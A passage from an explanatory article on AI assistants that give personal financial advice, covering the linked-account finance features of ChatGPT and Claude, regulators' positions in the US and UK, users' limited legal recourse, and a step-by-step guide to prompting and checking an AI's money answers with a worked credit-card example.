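These disclaimers don't stop the assistants from answering. In November 2025, after reports that it had barred ChatGPT from giving specific medical, legal or financial advice, OpenAI said nothing had changed (Kanchwala, 2025, *'No Change In Our Terms', ChatGPT Exec Denies Reports Of Restrictions*).

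A disclaimer also doesn't determine whether the Advisers Act applies, because that depends on what a company does. Registered advisers have much less freedom to use such disclaimers. The SEC warned in 2019 that a contract with an ordinary client may be misleading if it appears to waive claims that the client can't legally give up.

### How linked bank accounts change the question

In 2026 AI companies began asking users to connect their financial accounts, which makes the advice much more personal. OpenAI launched its finance feature for US Pro subscribers on May 15, extended it to Plus subscribers in June, and had opened it to free users by November. Once users connect their accounts through Plaid, a company that links apps to banks, ChatGPT can see their balances, transactions, investments and debts.

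In a sample answer from OpenAI's launch post, ChatGPT reviews the recent spending of someone earning $110,000 a year, recommends limits of $450 a month for dining and $300 for shopping, and suggests automatically moving $500 a month into savings. More than 50 finance professionals helped evaluate the feature, and OpenAI reports that its default model scored 79 out of 100 on the company's own test. The Next Web points out that the product carries a disclaimer but is designed to feel like professional advice.

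Anthropic followed on November 5 with a test version of Claude Personal Finance for paying US subscribers. *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Claude can access up to two years of transactions and that the feature has no sponsored recommendations. Unlike ChatGPT, Claude can't access investment holdings, according to *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (EconoTimes, 2026). This difference could matter legally, because an assistant that reviews a user's portfolio is closer to giving advice on securities than one that only finds duplicate subscriptions.

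Neither feature can move money. *Osaic's Shannon Reid warns against sharing bank data with ChatGPT* (Cohen, 2026) describes other products that go further. Meta's assistant Muse can pay for online purchases once the user approves, and the brokerage Robinhood introduced trading by AI agents in May. OpenAI is working with the software company Intuit to let users apply for recommended credit cards inside ChatGPT. If OpenAI earned a fee on each application, it would have a conflict of interest much like a broker's. OpenAI doesn't mention such fees in its launch post.

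Responsibility is also harder to assign when software carries out a transaction. OpenAI's service terms make users responsible for transactions that its agents make on their behalf. US law limits bank customers' losses from unauthorized electronic transfers, but a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorized if the customer gave account access to the person who made it. It is unclear how that rule applies to an AI agent that misinterprets its instructions.

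Regulated firms can also keep their chatbots' answers from counting as advice. Fortune (2026) reports that the investment company Fidelity's assistant, Freya, answers personal finance questions but makes clear that its responses aren't advice. So even when an answer comes from a well-known financial company, a fiduciary may not be responsible for it.

### What regulators have done

US financial regulators have focused on financial firms that use AI rather than companies that make AI assistants. In 2023 the SEC proposed rules on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive technology, including AI, but withdrew them in June 2025. The SEC's director of investment management has since told advisers not to wait for guidance on AI, according to *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (The Professions Cloud, October 21, 2026). Advisers must therefore apply their existing duties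 when they use AI.

FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, took the same approach in a June 2024 notice, reminding brokers that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. FINRA has authority only over its member firms, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't operate as brokers. In September, Misra (2026) wrote in *5 acute AI compliance risks advisors face* that regulators were stressing advisory firms' fiduciary and disclosure obligations, and that human oversight of AI's answers was often the solution.

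The CFPB may have more power over AI assistants than either of them. In a June 2023 report, it warned that banks could break the law if their chatbots gave customers wrong information. Its founding statute also covers companies that advise consumers on "individual financial matters", including debt, and bans them from unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. The statute excludes publications that aren't tailored to a particular consumer, but an assistant that writes a debt repayment plan from someone's bank records could well be covered. The CFPB would have to choose to test this, though, and the Trump administration sharply cut back its enforcement in 2025.

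Shannon Reid, the president of the advisory firm Osaic, told Cohen that she would never give her bank details to a "totally unregulated AI tool". Osaic has more than 10,000 advisers who compete with such tools, and "totally unregulated" goes too far because general consumer protection law still applies. For example, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 after the Federal Trade Commission took action against it for advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one. An AI company that promised advice as good as a fiduciary's would run a similar risk, which helps explain the disclaimers.

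Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has taken a clearer position on general-purpose assistants. According to Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, the FCA considers that people who use them are not receiving regulated financial advice. Fatchett argues that this conclusion deserves serious scrutiny. The objection has some merit, because advising people as a business on whether to buy or sell a particular investment normally requires authorization in Britain.

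British users of AI financial advice lack the protections that come with regulated advice, such as free access to the Financial Ombudsman Service. But the FCA found that more than a quarter of UK consumers trust AI for financial advice, according to PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026).

The FCA doesn't seem to be in a hurry to change this. The Mills Review, which it commissioned, was published on July 6 and recommended neither AI-specific regulation nor a new boundary around regulated advice (Brinsa, *Advice Without an Adviser*, 2026). In October the FCA urged AI providers to make the limits of their financial guidance clearer and said it would include six of the review's recommendations in its existing work (EconoTimes, *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits*, 2026). Clearer warnings may help some users, but they don't give anyone a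 way to recover a loss.

### What Americans want

Most Americans want at least as much protection when AI is involved in a financial decision as when it isn't. In the Consumer Reports survey of 4,073 adults in autumn 2025, 43% said people should have the same protections whether or not AI is involved, 38% said they need more when it is, and 4% favored fewer. In the same survey, 57% said current laws and regulations don't adequately protect them from the risks of AI in financial services, 8% said they do, and 35% were unsure.

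The survey was about financial companies' decisions, such as turning down a loan, so it doesn't directly measure opinion on asking ChatGPT about investments. It also predates the finance features of 2026. Still, the answers suggest many people would dislike the terms they have accepted.

Consumer Reports also asked who should be most responsible if an AI agent made a harmful financial decision without the customer's specific approval:

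- the financial company that provided the agent: 33%
- either the financial company or the tech company, depending on fault: 25%
- either company or the customer, depending on the situation: 14%
- the tech company that built it: 6%
- the customer: 6%
- unsure: 15%

Few respondents wanted to hold the customer mainly responsible, which is roughly what OpenAI's terms do. But the question was about an agent supplied by a financial company, and people might blame the tech company more if it were the only company involved.

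### What a user could recover

Suppose a 45-year-old who pays $20 a month for ChatGPT wants to borrow $20,000 from a traditional IRA, a tax-deferred retirement account. ChatGPT tells them they have 90 days to put the money back. They try to return it on day 75, but the limit is 60 days. If their federal tax rate is 22%, they owe $4,400 in income tax and a 10% early withdrawal penalty of $2,000, or $6,400 in total. The true loss is somewhat smaller because they would have paid tax on the money in retirement anyway.

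Their first step should be to ask whether the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) will accept the late repayment. The IRS lets people certify that they missed the deadline for certain reasons, including serious illness or a mistake by a financial institution, but a chatbot's mistake isn't one of them. They could request an individual ruling, but that is slow and expensive.

A user with a claim against OpenAI can file in small claims court. Otherwise, they must notify the company and try to settle the dispute informally for up to 60 days before going to arbitration. Even if they win, the terms limit OpenAI's liability to the $240 they paid over the past year, less than 4% of the tax bill. The limit would be $100 for a free user and $120 for someone paying the same price for Claude. OpenAI could also argue that the tax bill is an indirect loss, which its terms exclude.

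The user could try to get around the limit. California law, which governs the contract, doesn't let companies exempt themselves in advance from liability for fraud or deliberate harm, but an ordinary wrong answer involves neither. The user could also claim negligent misrepresentation, which would require showing that OpenAI was careless and that relying on the answer was reasonable. OpenAI would point to its warnings. Product liability law is unlikely to help, because it generally doesn't cover purely financial losses.

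In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812 after its website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about discounted bereavement fares. The decision doesn't bind US courts. It also concerned a company's responsibility for information about its own fares, whereas OpenAI doesn't write the rules for retirement accounts.

The user can complain to the FTC or their state's attorney general, who may investigate a pattern of deception but rarely recover one person's money. Under OpenAI's terms, users can't join a class action unless the company agrees to a class settlement, so many small losses could go uncompensated.

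It is hard to tell how common such losses are. PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults from Pearl.com, a professional services platform that may benefit from doubts about chatbots. In that survey, 19% reported losing more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. If that is a share of all adults, it is very hard to reconcile with NerdWallet's 2026 survey, in which only about 2% of adults had acted on AI's advice and found that it hurt their finances.

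If a human adviser had given the same wrong deadline, the client would have a better chance of recovering the money. They would normally sue under state law for negligence or breach of fiduciary duty, and the adviser's insurance might pay. They could not claim damages under the Advisers Act, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979) that clients can use the Act only to cancel an adviser's contract and get their fees back. A broker's customer can take the firm to FINRA arbitration. In either case the client would still have to prove what the adviser told them, which is easier for the ChatGPT user, who has the conversation in writing.

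## How to put a money question to AI and check the answer

AI handles some money questions much better than others, so the first step is to decide what kind of question you have. The next steps are to write the prompt, check the answer, and, for large decisions, consult a person as well.

### Sort the question

| What you want | Leave it to AI? | Second source |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation of a term or rule | Mostly yes | The page it cites, if you plan to act on the answer |
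| A calculation | Yes for simple sums, no for a whole tax return | A calculator or tax software |
| A plan | As a first draft | A person, if a mistake would be expensive |
| A particular product | No | The provider's own page and a few competitors' |

AI is safest to use for explanations. Choukhmane told Morga that he would encourage people to use it to "explain and define", such as to learn how a mutual fund differs from an index fund. The chatbots in the Which? test also did best on general questions, such as how equity release works. Josh Wilson, who ran the test, explains in Rowe's podcast *Can AI replace financial advice?* that choosing a form of equity release for a particular homeowner is much harder for them, because the choice depends on the homeowner's age, savings and house value.

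Experts seem divided on using AI for calculations. El Issa and Renter think a chatbot is probably good enough to work out how monthly savings will grow at a given interest rate. Andrew Lo, the MIT finance professor who co-wrote two of the studies described earlier, urges great care with calculations about your own situation, according to Moneywise's *MIT professor says we should be 'very, very careful' when asking AI*. Both views can be right, because savings growth takes one formula and a few numbers, while retirement income depends on taxes, benefits and many assumptions, any of which could be wrong.

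The usual problem with AI's financial plans is that they leave things out. When Kimberly Palmer, a personal finance expert at NerdWallet, asked ChatGPT about saving for college, it gave her a helpful chart of monthly targets but didn't explain how to balance them against saving for retirement.

Products need the most checking, partly because AI brings them up unasked. In the simulation study, Choukhmane and colleagues found high-yield savings accounts in 59% of GPT-5.2's answers but only 3.5% of people's prompts. Vanguard investment products appeared in 7% of answers. These are ordinary suggestions, but a reader can mistake a named product for the best of several the AI compared, even if it compared none. The best savings rate can change within a week or two, and Wilson notes that a chatbot may not recognize that a page is out of date. Stock picks are riskier still. A planner quoted by AARP,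 the organization for older Americans, warns that buying four or five stocks based on incorrect data could be disastrous for someone who invests a large part of their retirement savings.

### What to put in the prompt

Most people in the simulation study left out dollar amounts when they described their finances. A useful prompt includes:

- your age, country and state
- your take-home income and how secure it is
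- your monthly spending on essentials
- each debt, with its balance and interest rate
- your savings, and whether they are in a bank, a retirement account or investments
- when you will need the money
- how much cash you must be able to get at quickly
- the largest loss you could afford, in dollars

It is easy to forget to name the country in the question. When Which? asked about travel insurance for existing medical conditions without mentioning the UK, ChatGPT and Gemini answered that insurers look back 60 to 180 days. British insurers generally want to know about at least the past two to five years, so a traveler who believed the chatbots might fail to declare an illness. The question includes a dollar loss because a label such as "average risk" can change the advice a lot.

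Lo suggests telling the AI to act as a fee-only fiduciary adviser and asking for five things: a basic strategy, its key assumptions, the risks, what could invalidate the plan, and what information is missing. The assumptions and the missing information are probably the most useful, since they give you something specific to check. Assigning the role doesn't place the AI under any legal duty, but a structured prompt that included a similar role improved GPT-5.2's advice in the simulation.

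It also helps to tell the AI to ask you questions before it answers. When Which? asked how much it could borrow for a mortgage, most of the tools asked about income and the deposit, but you can't count on that. Wilson warns that simplifying an answer can remove something important, so you could ask for the full answer first and a shorter, plainer version afterward.

I would leave out gender and race unless the question depends on them. In a test of seven chatbots, described in the University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*, Meta AI steered women toward safer portfolios with fewer stocks, and DeepSeek told African Americans to keep no cash on hand. The advice didn't always differ by gender or race, and it was sound overall. Leaving out gender usually won't make the answer worse, but it can matter for a question about how long savings must last, since women live longer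 on average.

### What to leave out

An AI assistant never needs your Social Security number, account numbers, passwords or home address to answer a money question. Many people share them anyway. The best figures come from NerdWallet's survey. El Issa and Renter report that, of the people who had asked a chatbot about money, these shares had given one:

- their credit score: 38%
- interest rates on their debts: 34%
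- debt balances: 27%
- bank or credit card statements: 15%
- health insurance documents: 14%
- account numbers: 10%
- their Social Security number: 9%

The first three can improve the answer and do little harm. The 9% is the worrying figure. It amounts to about 2% of all US adults, or roughly 6 million people, though the estimate is based on only about 45 respondents. In the survey, 76% of Americans said they were concerned about sharing sensitive financial information with a chatbot, but that concern doesn't seem to stop people.

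Typing figures into the prompt is safer than uploading a statement, which usually shows your name, address and at least part of an account number. The Week's *What not to share when using AI for personal finance help* suggests giving ranges for your salary or debt, which works well for general questions. Rounding to the nearest few hundred dollars rarely changes the advice, but it's better to give exact interest rates because they often determine the answer.

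Palmer also recommends checking the privacy settings, where you can sometimes stop a company from using your chats to train its models. For a single question, typing in a few figures is usually enough, so you don't need to link a bank account.

### Check the answer

These checks take a few minutes, and you can stop at the first one that turns up a serious problem.

1. Ask for references and open them. Choukhmane recommends asking for trusted sources so that you can verify the answer. Make sure that the page exists, covers your country and supports what the AI told you. Be careful with the links themselves, because 14% of the users in NerdWallet's survey had followed one from a chatbot that seemed suspicious or misleading. It is safer to type a bank's or government agency's address yourself.

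2. Ask again in a fresh conversation. Which? reinstalled the browser before each question because earlier questions can influence later answers. Starting a new chat with any memory feature turned off does much the same job. If the main recommendation changes, the prompt probably lacks an important fact, or the decision is closer than either answer suggests. Getting the same answer tells you little, since AI models mostly repeat themselves.

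3. Change one fact that ought to matter. If you need the money in one year instead of 20, the share in stocks should fall sharply. If it doesn't, the AI is probably giving you generic advice.

4. Redo the arithmetic. Ask for the formula and the numbers that went into it, then use a calculator. An answer that gives only a total is hard to check.

5. Look up limits and rates on an official page. For 2026, the IRS (2025) raised the most that people can put into a 401(k) from $23,500 to $24,500, and the IRA limit from $7,000 to $7,500. An AI that relied on a year-old page would be $1,000 too low on the first and $500 too low on the second. Check which year the page covers, especially around the new year. For the rate on your own card or savings account, use your latest statement.

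The checks are worth doing even when an answer reads well. A finance professor writing for Live Science argues that obvious errors are safer because people notice them and look for help. A wrong answer that sounds fluent and confident can keep someone managing a problem alone long after they should have asked for help.

### A worked example

Suppose you have $6,000 in a savings account that pays 4% and owe $4,000 on a credit card at 22%. The card rate is close to the average of 22.36% that the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Credit* gives for accounts charged interest in August 2026. The 4% is an assumption, and a lower savings rate would strengthen the case for paying off the card.

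Compare keeping the debt for a year with paying it off today:

- interest on the card: $4,000 × 0.22 = $880
- interest the same $4,000 would earn in savings: $4,000 × 0.04 = $160
- gain from paying off the card: $880 − $160 = $720

The $2,000 you would keep as a cushion earns $80 whichever you choose, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The $880 is right only if you would otherwise pay just the interest each month and still owe $4,000 at the end of the year. If you would have paid the debt down gradually, the gain is smaller. Tax on savings interest makes the gain slightly larger. Someone who pays 22% federal tax on that interest keeps only about $125 of the $160, which raises the gain to about $755.

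The main reason to hesitate before paying off the card is that you would have less savings for an emergency. Each $1,000 you keep in savings instead of putting toward the card costs $180 a year, so paying off $3,000 and keeping $3,000 would gain you $540 a year and forgo another $540. Keeping that money might be worth it if you expect to lose your job. You may be able to borrow on the card again in an emergency, but the issuer can cut your limit, and many landlords don't take cards.

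A prompt for this question could read:

> I'm 34, live in Ohio and take home about $3,000 a month. My essentials cost about $2,000 and my job is secure. I have $6,000 in a savings account at 4% and owe $4,000 on a credit card at 22%. I expect no large bills this year. Should I use my savings to pay off the card? Show the cost of each option over one year, list your assumptions and tell me what would change your answer.

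| | A good answer | A poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Pay off the $4,000 now, then rebuild your savings | Save three to six months' expenses before tackling the card |
| Arithmetic | $880 − $160 = $720, with $2,000 left | $880 − $240 = $640 |
| Assumptions | No promotional rate on the card and no penalty for withdrawing savings | None given |
| What would change it | A likely job loss or a large bill due soon | "Everyone's situation is different" |
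| Next step | Ask the card issuer for the exact payoff amount | Apply for a named balance-transfer card, with no source for its rate |

The poor recommendation sounds prudent, which makes it easy to accept. With essentials at $2,000 a month, a three-month emergency fund would take the whole $6,000, so an AI that applied that rule mechanically would advise leaving the card unpaid. In the simulation, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency funds in most of its answers but was bad at telling people when to spend them. Choukhmane and colleagues didn't test credit card questions, so their study doesn't show how often AI makes this mistake.

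The $640 comes from counting interest on all $6,000, although $2,000 of it stays in the account. The error doesn't change the decision here, but it could in a closer case.

You can test whether the AI is using your numbers by changing the card's rate to 0% for the next 12 months. Paying early would then save no interest and lose you $160 in savings interest. The advice should switch to making the minimum payments, keeping the rest of the money in savings and clearing the card before the 0% period ends. If the AI still tells you to pay off "high-interest debt" at once, it is repeating a general rule instead of using your numbers.

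### When to pay for a human adviser

An adviser is most likely to be worth the fee when a decision involves a lot of money, is hard to reverse and depends on several sets of rules. Taking a pension as a lump sum, selling a business and dividing assets in a divorce all qualify. The card debt doesn't qualify, and two hours with an adviser would cost about $614 at the average rate, most of the $720 you stand to gain.

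The averages below come from Envestnet's *Average Financial Planning Retainer Fee Surges 52% Since 2023* (2026) and O'Shea's *What Will a Financial Advisor Cost You?*, which also gives the range for robo-advisers.

| How you pay | Typical price in 2026 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| By the hour | $307 | $921 for three hours |
| For a single plan | $2,926 | $2,926 once |
| Monthly subscription | $595 | $7,140 a year |
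| Annual retainer | $6,815 | $6,815 a year |
| Share of the assets managed | 0.96% a year | $2,400 a year on $250,000 |
| Robo-adviser | 0.25% to 0.50% a year | $625 to $1,250 a year on $250,000 |

Envestnet sells software to advisers, and 291 of the 491 advisers in its survey came through its own planning business, so its sample may not be typical. The 0.96% figure is probably too low for smaller accounts. Among the advisers that NerdWallet reviews, O'Shea found average fees of 1.1% to 1.5% on $250,000.

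People who need help with only a few decisions can save thousands of dollars by paying for planning alone, according to Bromelkamp's *You Don't Have to Hand Over Your Investments* (2026). At the average prices, someone with $500,000 would pay $2,926 once for a plan, compared with $4,800 every year for management, but would have to carry out the plan themselves. Finding an adviser may also take some searching, since fewer than 2% of the SEC-registered advisers in NerdWallet's analysis charge only hourly or fixed fees. Many more combine such fees with a percentage of assets, and readers can ask whether these advisers will take on a single piece of work.

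O'Shea recommends fee-only advisers, who earn no commissions on what they recommend. It helps to read part 2 of the adviser's Form ADV before the first meeting. It is filed with the SEC and describes fees, conflicts of interest and disciplinary history in plain English. AI can help you prepare by explaining unfamiliar terms and turning your worries into a list of questions, which may save some billable time. Vereckey reports that Choukhmane thinks AI can also help people carry out their adviser's recommendations between meetings.

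### Free help

Someone whose debts are larger than their savings may need a credit counselor more than a financial adviser. The National Foundation for Credit Counseling, a nonprofit, connects people with counselors online or at 800-388-2227, according to the NFCC's *Get the Financial Help You Need*. Many universities, military bases and credit unions also offer free or low-cost credit counseling, AARP reports. Calling the lender first is worthwhile because most lenders have programs that reduce monthly payments for people at risk of falling behind, even if they don't advertise them.

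Counselors approved by the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) give free help to people having trouble with rent or a mortgage. The mortgage company Fannie Mae gives their number as 855-437-3243. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) counted more than 4,200 such counselors across all states, but warned that thousands could lose their certification and jobs without HUD's support.
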